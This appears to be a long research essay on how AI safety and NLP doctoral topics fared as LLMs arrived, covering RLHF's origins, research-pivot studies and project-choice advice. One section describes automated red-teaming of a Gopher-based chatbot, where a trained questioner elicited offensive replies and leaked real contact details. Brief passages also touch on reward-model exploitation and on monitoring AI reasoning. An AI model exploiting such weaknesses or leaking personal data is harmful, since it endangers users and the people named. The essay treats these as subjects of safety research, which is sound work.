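where V is the value under the original weights. Suppose ε = 0.01, staying is worth 0.3 and leaving would be worth 0.9. The agent values leaving at only 0.009, so it stays. Nothing it observes in the room can change its mind, because each environment and its twin look the same from there. It will consider leaving only if the expected value of staying falls to 0.01 or below.

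Hutter and Shane Legg had defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward across all such environments, using the same kind of weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. Leike showed that with a different prior AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent can, and that for some choice of weights, doing nothing scores almost as well as possible. A dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike described such choices as "unlucky or adversarial". But the definition of AIXI doesn't rule them out, so he concluded that AIXI could only be a relative standard of intelligence.

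Another method, Thompson sampling, avoids the trap of the dogmatic prior. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. Eventually it draws one in which leaving the room is worthwhile, and leaves. Leike proved that such an agent eventually acts about as well as possible from the position its earlier choices have left it in, though those choices may have done damage it can't undo.

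### The origin of RLHF

After a six-month fellowship at Oxford, Leike joined DeepMind to do experimental safety research, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and four colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the experiment that led to RLHF. In Leike's thesis, the agent simply receives a reward at every step. The 2017 team instead inferred the rewards from people's choices, as follows:

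1. The agent acts in a video game or a simulated robot body, at first more or less at random.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model learns to assign more total reward to the clips that people prefer.
4. An RL algorithm trains the agent on the predicted rewards, while people go on comparing new clips.

Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well on standard movement tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the best-known demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

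The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. One agent then learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score, and could repeat the same rally endlessly. Its reward model had learned from clips of beginner play, so it was unreliable for judging the trained agent's behaviour. Skalse's later theorems on optimising learned rewards are about this problem.

By 2020 OpenAI researchers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to write summaries. Jan Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which used RLHF to train models to follow all kinds of instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. A short MATS profile, *Jan Leike*, credits him with prototyping RLHF at DeepMind and working on InstructGPT and ChatGPT. He now co-leads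 alignment research at Anthropic.

RLHF does not use the thesis's theorems about priors or AIXI. Leike worked on this theory a little longer, and in 2017 *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, tested AIXI and related agents experimentally. Aslanides's online guide to these agents, *Roger the robot :)*, recommends Leike's thesis to readers who want a fuller introduction. The results thus remained useful within a small theoretical field. Leike brought to the new work mainly his knowledge of RL, including the deep RL on Atari games that the first chapter of his thesis reviews.

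Leike had changed direction before LLMs existed and had never expected quick applications from this thesis, so their arrival did not undermine it. He compared his work to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which came more than four decades before a computer beat a world champion. He also wrote that neural networks easily outperformed practical approximations of AIXI. Once at DeepMind, he gave career advice in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview with 80,000 Hours. His team wanted to hire people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience and then put them to work on safety, which was roughly the path he had taken.

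The 2017 experiments were on games and robots, like most safety research of the time, so Leike's move does not show that he foresaw LLMs. The method transferred well because it needs only people who can compare two examples of behaviour, and comparing two backflips is no easier for them than comparing two paragraphs.

### Perez's search for harmful replies

Perez came to AI safety through language. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in a 2018 paper. In debate, AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a person can judge an argument about a question too hard to answer alone. Perez (2022) names that paper as the inspiration for *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models*, a New York University thesis.

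In a 2019 study, programs tried to persuade a question-answering model of an assigned answer by quoting sentences from a passage. People then read only the quoted sentences, about 3 instead of 18. When the best methods chose the sentences, people answered 73% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 82% for people who read the whole passage. Choosing the sentences most similar to the question gave 70%, so the competition between answers added only a little.

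In the thesis, Perez presents this study as early evidence that language models can predict what people will find convincing and therefore help train other models. He makes a similar connection for retrieval-augmented generation, a now widely used method in which a model looks up documents before it answers. That connection is looser because the system learned from questions with known answers rather than from people's preferences. Doctoral students often have to find a common theme for papers they wrote for different reasons, but Perez's papers were all about language models.

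The last study in the thesis is the closest to current safety work. *Red teaming* means attacking a system in order to find its faults before others do. People had usually written the attacks by hand, which limited their number and variety. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated the search for faults in a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind had trained:

1. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions.
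2. The chatbot answered each question.
3. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had provoked chatbots, judged whether each reply was offensive.

It labelled 3.7% of the replies offensive. The team could also search for other faults by changing the opening text and the test applied to the replies.

| What the team looked for | Questions | Replies found |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 500,000 | 18,444 |
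| At least 13 consecutive words from the training data | 500,000 | 1,709 |
| Phone numbers | 100,000 | 3,206 |
| Email addresses | 100,000 | 11,683 |

Many of the contact details were invented, but 479 different phone numbers and 749 email addresses appeared in the training data. Some belonged to real people. In other cases the chatbot gave a real hospital's number as its own.

The team then used RL to train the questioner to provoke offensive replies. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Milder training produced more varied questions and fewer offensive replies. Developers would want both kinds of search, since milder training finds many different faults and stronger training shows how badly a determined user could exploit a single fault.

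These counts depend on the automatic judge, which can mislabel replies or miss whole types of harm. Perez therefore recommends using the method in addition to human testing. The two methods did find different things, since 37 of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies were absent from a large collection of conversations that people had written to provoke chatbots. The figures are for one chatbot from 2021, but researchers can repeat the procedure on newer models because it doesn't require access to their internal workings.

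Supportive supervisors, industry contacts and funding helped make this doctorate possible, along with an early interest in language. The supervisors, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, were language researchers who supported the direction, and according to the acknowledgements, Cho taught Perez to "work on problems that will still matter". During an internship at DeepMind, Perez did the red-teaming study under Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and could use a model that no university could have trained. OpenAI provided early access to GPT-3 and free credits. The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships, and Open Philanthropy also paid for collaborators in the final year. Perez thanks Leike, Gleave and Krueger, among others, for help in understanding alignment. A student with the same idea but none of these contacts could have studied smaller public models,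 but not a chatbot as large as DeepMind's.

The thesis ends with an unsolved problem. Its methods assume that people can tell good answers from bad ones, but people often cannot when the questions are difficult or the computer code is complicated. Perez returned to debate, one proposed remedy. Perez's personal website lists a best-paper award at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 for work in which debates between more persuasive LLMs led to more truthful answers.

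### Jenner's first 18 months

Jenner started at Berkeley in 2022, so the shift to LLMs was nearly complete before Jenner had any results it could make less relevant. Jenner's idea of useful research did change, however. In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, Jenner describes an earlier belief, now considered mostly false, that experimental work was a poor fit. Most of Jenner's earlier projects had started from theory, with experiments as an afterthought, which made the experiments less motivating and made Jenner seem worse at them.

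Jenner had also become less enthusiastic about theoretical and conceptual research, mainly because doing useful work that way had turned out to be even harder than expected, and partly because experiments seemed more useful than before. He made exceptions for some of it, such as the work of the Alignment Research Center, a theory-focused organisation that Christiano founded.

This reflected a change in how Jenner thought alignment might succeed. Jenner had once expected researchers to find a basic plan and then solve the technical problems it raised. By the time of the post, Jenner's best guess was a long period of steadily improving methods that stayed just ahead of more capable systems. In that case, a modest improvement is worth having even if it isn't part of a complete solution. Jenner therefore advised most early doctoral students to spend less time searching for the best possible topic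 and more time on reasonable, broadly helpful research. Finished papers had misled Jenner about how projects begin, because they present the best case for a direction after the work is done.

Jenner listed the causes of these changes in order of importance: research experience, reading, conversations with people in Berkeley, and further thought.

### Learning or fitting in?

A commenter replied that almost all the changes were what one would expect from someone trying to "harmonize better with a nice social group" working together on AI risk. Jenner agreed that the new views were close to those common in academia and among certain safety researchers, including Christiano and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use untrusted AI safely. Jenner thought there were good reasons for the changes, such as specific arguments, new data and seeing what worked in practice, but that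 exposure to those views and a wish to fit in had probably played some part.

Jenner added that some of the old views had also been taken from other people. The idea that AI would lead either to utopia or to everyone's death had felt like accepted wisdom, and Jenner had never examined it closely. A comment by Christiano arguing that extinction was not nearly certain surprised Jenner. Jenner thought it was better to have heard both sides, whichever was right.

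The commenter then clarified that Jenner need not have copied anyone, since people may drift towards beliefs that make shared work feel worthwhile, such as the belief that every small contribution helps. Jenner answered that day-to-day motivation came mostly from enjoying research, and that the new views had not made the work more enjoyable overall. The post also contains some evidence against the commenter's version. Jenner worried less about early AI systems scheming against people but more about companies neglecting simple precautions, and was not much more optimistic in total. Someone choosing beliefs for comfort would probably have become more optimistic. This isn't evidence against ordinary conformity, though, because people can adopt a group's worries as well as its hopes.

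Jenner's account cannot settle whether he was conforming, because people who conform usually have sincere reasons. Chan, whose views changed similarly, also accepted that they had come to match those of the people around him. The two posts should therefore count as weaker evidence in favour of experiments than two independent judgements would.

Dated notes could be better evidence, because they would show whether a student's view changed after a failed project or after a move to a new office. A change of view is also more convincing when it goes against the student's own group, as when Shah lost faith in inverse reinforcement learning at CHAI while colleagues there were building on it. Forecasts help because events can contradict them. In the discussion under the post, Jenner gave a 25% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could fix most reported problems in software projects, including ones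 that take a developer days. But that forecast tests a view about the speed of AI progress. To test the view that experiments are more useful than theory, Jenner would have needed a different forecast, such as which of several current projects other researchers would still be using in three years.

Comparing students would provide even stronger evidence. If students in different groups see the same results and reach the same conclusion, the results are probably the reason. Skalse saw the same public evidence as Jenner and kept to theory, but they had different interests, and one pair proves little. Oxford would allow a better comparison because it allocates supervisors, so students with similar plans sometimes end up in different groups without choosing to. Researchers could record these students' views at the start of the doctorate, during it, and a few years after they leave. Views that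 students adopted to fit in should weaken once they join a different group.

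## Language researchers after ChatGPT, and the cost of changing topic

Safety students whose methods stopped being useful in 2022 could still study how to align the new systems. Many students in natural language processing (NLP), which aims to get computers to handle human language, were in a harder position because an LLM could now translate, summarise or classify text without the programs they were building. NLP has enough researchers to measure statistically how far they moved from their old topics. Studies of other fields give some idea of what researchers lose when they change topic.

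### Projects that lost their purpose

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of the period, and they described several waves of losses. Google's language model BERT broke records on many of the field's standard tests in late 2018, and Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, remembers people dropping a lot of projects. In 2020 Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the dissertation topics of recent students. One dissertation had taken five years, and Callison-Burch thought reproducing it would now take about a month. After ChatGPT, according to Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, many problems that a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day.

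Researchers often lose a single project to a faster competitor, as the Yale linguist Thomas McCoy pointed out, but ChatGPT eliminated entire types of research. Li, Han and colleagues explain which types were most exposed in *Defining a New NLP Playground* (2023). An older program for summarising news might parse the grammar of each sentence, extract the facts, plan the order of the summary and then write it. A student could spend a doctorate on one step, for example by looking for the best way to represent grammar or the best network for extracting facts. An LLM goes straight from the articles to the summary. "Dozens of Ph.D. theses lost their point", Li and colleagues wrote, because each had improved a step that no longer seemed necessary.

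In much of NLP, LLMs solved the practical problem that researchers had been studying. Most of the safety theses fared differently. Impact measures for small grids, for example, lost relevance because researchers turned to other systems, and the question behind them is still open. Other NLP questions just received less attention. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work on sentiment classification (deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative emotion). He told Quanta that such questions had become peripheral once the whole field turned to generating text. Some interviewees think the losses were smaller than they looked. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen was not worried, because she did not think anyone had solved language.

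### How students reacted

Callison-Burch said that some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student in the same department, recalled that students who had already started their dissertations "really had to pivot hard". Nobody Dugan knew left, but some practised "quiet quitting", working slowly and becoming cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered dropping out because the important work seemed to be happening in companies. Mooney thought the student might be right, but was glad the student stayed.

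Students had also struggled to predict the change. Dugan felt that anyone who wanted their work to matter for more than two or three years had to take a side on whether larger models would keep improving. A survey of the field in summer 2022 covered 30 contentious positions, including the claim that scale could solve practically any important problem. Dugan thought people who expected scale to lead to general intelligence sounded like "nutcases". ChatGPT came out a few months later. At the field's December conference the following year, Dugan saw little except papers on prompting and evaluating LLMs, and thought there were more people than good ideas.

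Michael now works on alignment and, at the time of the interviews, ran a safety laboratory at Scale AI. Nazneen Rajani, a former student of Mooney's, was at Hugging Face when the company dismissed part of its research team and told the rest to work on building LLMs or training them to follow instructions. Rajani helped reproduce ChatGPT with open methods and later founded a company. Julie Kallini, who began a doctorate at Stanford in 2023, decided to learn the fundamentals of machine learning well because specialising only in trends that might pass seemed unwise.

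Only Dugan and Kallini were still students when Quanta interviewed them. Most of the others were professors or had senior jobs in industry, and Dugan could speak only for friends. The interviews are good evidence of how abrupt the change was, but they can't show how many students left.

### The advice of 2023

Some research groups responded with lists of research topics. Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023) wrote one, *Has It All Been Solved?*, for students who kept asking what was left. Members of their University of Michigan laboratory, mostly students, put ideas on sticky notes, grouped them and expanded the groups into 14 areas with 45 research directions. Each direction had to be rich enough for a thesis, affordable for a university and possible without paying a company for access to its model. The list included translation for languages with little written text, sign language, how children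 learn to speak, and complex reasoning.

Inspired by this list, Li and colleagues proposed more than 20 further thesis-sized directions. They focused more on LLMs themselves, for example on why these models can learn a task from a few examples in their input. They also recommended work on factual accuracy, creative writing, learning from video and speech, and better evaluation.

A student who took this advice in autumn 2023 is now in the fourth year of a doctorate, so it is possible to see how some of the directions turned out:

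- **Complex reasoning.** Ignat and colleagues noted that LLMs made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and suggested connecting them to calculators, code interpreters and search engines. Such connections are now routine. In July 2025, less than two years after that student started, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their models had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A thesis built on the weaknesses of 2023 would have lost most of its examples.
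- **Factual accuracy.** Li and colleagues wanted to know how models combine what they absorbed in training with outside documents, so that they would invent less. LLMs still sometimes give a confident false answer when they lack the facts, so a thesis on this question would not have run out of material.
- **Learning from less data.** Children learn to speak from far less language than an LLM needs, and Ignat and colleagues hoped that studying children would show how to close the gap. The gap is still enormous. Developers made LLMs much better without closing it, so the question has lasted, but mainly as a scientific one.

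Ignat and colleagues had deliberately left out many tasks on which LLMs merely lagged, such as summarising. Complex reasoning turned out to be another task of this kind. It is hard to tell whether a limit will last when the only evidence is that current models fail, and the laboratory had no way to test this.

### The precedent of machine translation

Saphra, Cho (who supervised Perez's thesis) and two colleagues looked to an earlier shock for guidance in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023). The paper begins with a 2005 talk in which Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, showed machine translation researchers a chart of one system's accuracy against the amount of text used to train it. Accuracy kept rising as the training text grew past a trillion words. According to one of the four writers, who attended the talk, doctoral students despaired over unfinished dissertations and professors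 expected to lose their grants.

Och's system had two main parts. One learned from pairs of translated texts, which were scarce. The other, a language model, scored how natural a sentence was in the target language by using counts of short word sequences. It could learn from any text in that language, so Google could keep enlarging it. Each doubling of that text added roughly the same amount to the system's accuracy score.

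For several years, large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English. Academic groups pooled their resources, and in 2013 one of them won convincingly with modest hardware, helped by KenLM, a program that ran the large language models then used in translation with far fewer computing resources. Saphra and colleagues conclude that a gap in scale is temporary and that researchers can help to close it. But this gap lasted eight years, longer than a typical doctorate, and they acknowledge that the computing power used for modern LLMs has grown much faster than hardware has improved.

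Saphra and colleagues call several other lessons durable. One is that when data are plentiful, general methods that use more data beat methods with built-in linguistic knowledge. In the translation era, researchers spent years adding grammar and meaning to their systems, and Saphra and colleagues could name no lasting invention that resulted. Another lesson is that new ideas have more room where data are scarce. Google's system at first translated only between Arabic and English, and people had to collect text for other languages one at a time. In 2023, machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

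Evaluation also becomes harder as systems improve, because the remaining errors are subtle. The usual automatic score for translations often disagreed with human judges, and the judges themselves tended to reward superficial qualities, which is also a problem in RLHF. Finally, progress can change course abruptly, as it did when neural networks ended a decade of steady improvement in the older kind of translation system. Saphra and colleagues therefore advised researchers to keep trying methods that might only work well on future hardware.

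The comparison shows that a field can survive such a shock, since machine translation later produced ideas that LLMs depend on. It is less reassuring for individual students. The field was flourishing in 2005, but later research did not build on a thesis from that year about adding grammar to translation systems.

### How far established researchers moved

By 2026 there was enough data to measure how researchers had responded to LLMs. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) compared where 4,181 established authors published between 2015 and 2020 with where they published between 2021 and 2026. Each had published at least three NLP papers in the first period, which made up at least half of their output, and at least one more since.

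The share of these researchers' papers in the main programmes of NLP conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points. Most of these papers stayed in the field, as the share in Findings, a second tier the conferences introduced in 2020, rose by 14.8 points. NLP outlets overall lost about 9 points, while general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR gained 8.6. Yearly figures show that this shift was still under way at the end of the period. General machine learning conferences accounted for about 4% of these researchers' papers in 2015 and 31% in 2025.

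Researchers can send their papers to different conferences without changing topic. Jurgens separated the two by estimating how much of the shift between conferences would have happened if authors had kept the same mix of topics. Under a broad classification of topics, 58% of the gain at machine learning conferences came from authors sending work on the same topics to different venues. Changes in topic contributed more to the decline at NLP conferences. Under a finer classification, authors who moved away from NLP conferences had also changed their topics noticeably more than those who stayed.

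Authors also had a reason to change conferences without changing topics. Jurgens matched papers with similar content and found that those at machine learning conferences received about 75% more citations, but doesn't claim that the conference caused the difference.

Seniority made little difference. Authors who had been publishing for three years or less in 2020 moved about as much as those who had been publishing for more than fifteen, and no difference by career age remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. Highly cited authors' share at NLP conferences, however, fell 8.4 points less than that of the least cited authors, although they gained as much at machine learning conferences.

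New researchers also shifted away from NLP conferences. Jurgens looked at the first three NLP papers that each new researcher published as first author. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published most of these papers at NLP conferences, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The shift also appeared in a smaller group of confirmed doctoral students, after controlling for where their advisers had published.

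An LLM classified papers as NLP or not, and about a fifth of those it accepted from machine learning conferences were about something else, so the measured gain there is probably somewhat too large. The way Jurgens chose the authors matters more for judging how much researchers lost in the shift. Jurgens removed 1,222 of the 5,403 authors who met the first conditions because they had published no NLP paper since 2020. They could have left research, joined a company that doesn't publish or moved to another subject. The uniform result across career ages therefore applies only to people who kept publishing on NLP.

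### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured what usually happens to researchers who change topic, using 25.8 million papers from across science. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its author had cited before. If R lists how often each journal appears in the author's earlier references, and r does the same for the new paper, the size of the pivot is

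pivot = 1 − (R · r) / (|R| × |r|)

The fraction is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if it cites none of them. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and a new paper cites B 20 times and journal C 15 times. Then R · r = 40 × 20 = 800, the lengths of the two lists are 50 and 25, and the pivot is 1 − 800/1,250 = 0.36. If the new paper cited only journal C, the pivot would be 1.

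Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers closest to their author's earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. This gap appeared across fields, career stages and levels of funding. It also appeared when events such as COVID-19 pushed or pulled researchers into new areas.

An anonymous evaluator reviewed the working paper for The Unjournal shortly before *Nature* published the final version. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the method but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the rewards of a pivot might come at a different time, or that journals' preferences might have changed, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

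Measuring pivots by the journals and conferences a researcher cites could mislead in a field like NLP. When colleagues start sending the same kind of work to different conferences, anyone who cites that work will appear to have changed topic, even if they haven't. Timing also matters for students, because a paper that becomes widely read only after ten years may benefit science but doesn't help its author's first job application.

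### Changing field before the doctorate

Established researchers give up a reputation and a network of colleagues when they change fields. Applicants to doctoral programmes have little of either, so one might expect a change to hurt them less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with 171,347 applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the doctoral programme.

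They measured the distance between two subjects by comparing the words in each subject's published abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average pivot was 0.305, about the distance from physics to astronomy. Someone making an average pivot was 0.80 percentage points less likely to be admitted than applicants to the same programme in the same year with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds. The overall admission rate was 15.0%, so this is a relative drop of 5.3%, about the same as the drop from having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

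Among those who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower *graduation hazard*, the rate at which remaining students finish. If 30% of the remaining students would normally finish in a given year, about 27% would at the lower rate. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Students who pivoted published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. They were also no more likely to be among the most cited of their year, so there was no sign that a few great successes made up for the delays.

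A recommendation letter from someone in the new field might help. Xiang and colleagues found that the admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants who had one, but the difference was statistically significant on only two of their three measures of distance.

The effects are modest, and the study cannot show that pivoting caused them. For example, a taste for novelty might lead someone both to change subject and to leave a programme early. Xiang and colleagues also think the real disadvantage after enrolment may be larger than they measured, because admissions committees had already chosen the applicants they expected to do well.

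The changes they studied also happened before the doctorate began. A student who switches from reward learning to LLM evaluations in the third year already has an adviser, a place and some of the relevant training. On this scale, a move from computer hardware to computer theory measures only 0.07, and a switch between two AI topics would probably be too small to measure. But a third-year student has less time left and may have to abandon finished work.

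### The cost of staying

A student whose topic is losing its purpose needs to compare what they would lose by moving with what they would lose by staying. The figures from Hill and from Xiang mostly cover voluntary moves between fields that continued to exist. COVID-19 came suddenly, but it did not make researchers' previous subjects obsolete.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, come closer to addressing the other half of the comparison. They studied the previous upheaval in machine learning, which began in 2012 when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks then displaced many of the field's dominant statistical methods. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the conferences NeurIPS or ICML in the decade before 2012, and recorded what they published there until 2022.

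Each year, a program compared the meaning of a researcher's new titles and abstracts with that of their earlier ones and gave a similarity score from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. Bao and colleagues compared each researcher with the same person in other years, after allowing for changes in the field and in co-authors. A score 10 points higher went with the following differences after 2012:

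| Outcome | Difference for 10 more points of similarity |
|---|---|
| Papers at the two conferences | About 0.28 more per year |
| Citation rank among that year's papers | About 1.8 percentile points lower |

Researchers who stayed close to their old work published more, but each of their papers received fewer citations. This was partly because old topics became unpopular. But about four-fifths of the citation penalty remained when the team compared papers only with others on the same topic from the same year. There was no such penalty before 2013.

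The citation penalty also took time to appear. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and largest in 2022, at about 2.8 percentile points for every 10 points of similarity. A doctoral student with two years left in 2013 could have finished the original thesis while losing almost no citations. Someone who planned a career using the same methods would have lost more each year. LLMs spread faster than the neural networks of the 2010s did, so the delay may have been shorter for NLP students, but nobody has measured it.

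This result seems to contradict the pivot penalty, since the researchers who moved furthest had the best-cited papers. The setting probably explains some of the difference. In a stable field, newcomers compete with people who know the subject better, but after 2012 much of the older knowledge lost its value for everyone at once. The measures also differ. Bao and colleagues counted applying neural networks to an old problem as a move, so their result doesn't imply that people should have abandoned their questions. They also saw only papers that the two conferences had accepted, so a rejected attempt to change topic lowered a researcher's number of papers but not their average citation rank.

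Bao and colleagues do not claim a causal effect. People whose skills suited neural networks may have moved further because they had more to gain, and others might not have done as well if they had moved as far. Among 926 matched pairs of similar researchers, those who had generally stayed close to their old work published about 0.84 more papers a year than those who had not. Their citation rank was about one percentile point lower, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

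The researchers in the sample were also much more experienced than doctoral students, having published for more than ten years on average when the change began. In 2012, 1,398 of them had usable papers at the two conferences, but by 2015 only 588 did. Those who dropped out of the data tended to be more junior, with fewer papers and citations, and the estimates are least informative about them.

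## Choosing a long alignment project now

Anyone choosing an alignment project in December 2026 has had much more warning of how LLMs can affect a research topic than NLP students who started in 2018. Students who apply to US doctoral programmes this winter will start in autumn 2027 and, at the median pace, finish in 2033. They can look for a topic that will still matter then, or organise the work so that they lose less if it doesn't.

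### Present systems or their successors

Shah began in AI safety by trying to infer the right goal for a superintelligent system. He now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where his team often plans three months to five years ahead. The team prepares for the problems it expects in that period and does not try to foresee every later one.

Expert advice can reverse during a long project. A few years ago, many safety researchers wanted developers to add alignment papers to LLMs' training text to make the models better at alignment research. According to Shah, the prevailing view is now close to the opposite, and researchers would rather filter such papers out. A student who had built a thesis on collecting them would have followed good advice and still ended up with work that most researchers no longer wanted. Projects on current models also give quick feedback, since a student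 can often test an idea within weeks.

Shah himself raises the best objection to this approach. He first worried about systems whose arguments people could not follow, and he thinks current models do not yet pose that problem. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about later systems, and a student could keep fixing faults in today's models without ever reaching the problem that worried him. Shah answers that researchers can already work on what makes that problem hard, such as the difficulty of checking a model's work, and improve their methods as models improve.

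Other researchers expect the first AI system that could take control from people to differ considerably from today's LLMs. It might learn mainly by updating a memory while in use, or learn to pursue goals before learning much about the world. On this view, a student should choose problems that would arise with any capable system, such as what happens when it optimises an imperfect reward.

One reason for caution is that people who worked on impact measures in the 2010s also thought they were studying agents in general, but their early methods assumed small worlds and a reward function that somebody had written down. Research on LLMs may remain useful after other systems replace them. A test that measures only behaviour can be run on any system that accepts the same tasks, and developers will probably use LLMs to build and monitor later systems. Some LLM research would transfer badly, though.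 Methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning are useless on a system that writes none, and a questionnaire that detects flattery in LLMs may not predict it in other systems. It is more useful to ask which features of present models a project needs, and how likely later systems are to keep them, than whether the project is about LLMs.

### What shorter papers and reusable work are worth

A simple formula shows how the length of a project affects the risk. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Let h be the rate per year at which topics become stranded, T the length of the project in years, and s the share of its value that the student can salvage if the topic becomes stranded first. On average, the student keeps this share of the project's value:

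exp(−hT) + s × (1 − exp(−hT))

The first term is the chance that the student finishes in time. The second is the chance that they don't, multiplied by s, the share of the project's value they can salvage. With h = 0.2, a topic has an 18% chance of becoming stranded within one year and 63% within five. If s = 0.3, a five-year project keeps 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.56 of its value on average, and a one-year project keeps 0.87.

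However, the 0.87 figure does not hold for five one-year papers on the same topic, because one change in the field can make all the remaining ones irrelevant. The table shows the two cases separately.

| Plan | h = 0.2, s = 0.3 | h = 0.2, s = 0.6 | h = 0.4, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result after five years | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Five yearly papers on one topic | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Five yearly papers, each on a topic still current when it begins | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

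Dividing the work into separate papers raises the share from 0.56 to 0.70, because every paper finished in time counts in full. The rest of the gain, from 0.70 to 0.87, requires the freedom to change topic each year. Few advisers allow that, and the formula leaves out the pivot penalty that researchers usually incur when they switch topics.

Reusable work helps long projects most. Raising s from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.19 to the single five-year result but less than 0.06 to a one-year paper. A student can raise s by making things that other researchers will need even if the favoured method changes, such as Casper's benchmark for interpretability tools.

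The formula also leaves out how much the finished work is worth. With the first set of inputs, a single five-year result is still the better choice if it would be worth at least 1.6 times as much as the five papers on changing topics. A student who drops every topic after twelve months will never solve the problems that take years. But a long project can produce papers along the way. Skalse's 2024 paper proved theorems about slightly wrong models of people using the STARC distance from a 2023 paper, which drew on a 2022 paper's analysis of what data leave undetermined.

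Two other simplifications make the results too optimistic. The formula treats a paper as safe once the student has finished it, but LLMs also made some finished work obsolete. It also holds h constant, but faster progress in AI may raise h.

### Waiting for better tools

AI tools for research improve every few months, so a student might wonder whether to wait for them. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona once made this argument about computers. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper that took two days to write, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. A researcher who waits w months before buying one will finish after

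w + N × 2^(−w/18)

months. Waiting never helps if the calculation would take less than about 26 months today. But a calculation of 41.2 months finishes about three months sooner if the researcher first takes a year off.

Waiting looks even better if tools double in speed every year. A task that takes four years if begun today would take two if begun a year later at twice the speed, so the researcher would finish in three years instead of four.

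The argument for waiting works only if researchers have to keep the tools they started with, but a student can switch to a new AI model when it comes out. If a student starts the four-year task now and doubles their speed with an upgrade each year, they complete a quarter of it in the first year and half in the second. The last quarter takes three months at four times the original speed, so they finish after two years and three months. A student who waits a year to start and then upgrades on the same dates finishes three months later.

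Waiting can still make sense for the parts of a project that a student can't upgrade partway through. For example, a student who collects thousands of human ratings of one model's answers may have to collect them again for the next model. It also makes sense to postpone a tedious step that better tools may soon do in an afternoon, and to do other work first. Both decisions rely on forecasts. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument for waiting, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The same is true of trends in AI tools.

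### Work that is worth more early, and work that is worth more late

Tools are only one reason it matters when work is done. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered how to schedule work against dangers that could destroy humanity's future. The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about it, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who starts decades early may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specialised research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

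Other kinds of work are worth more early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains most from correcting its course soon, and people who improve their skills early have longer to use them. The same applies to recruiting people and raising money. Ord thought efforts to grow a field or change its direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if they came early. He also saw a case for starting early on research whose stages must be done in order, but he was less certain because he did not know how many years such research needed.

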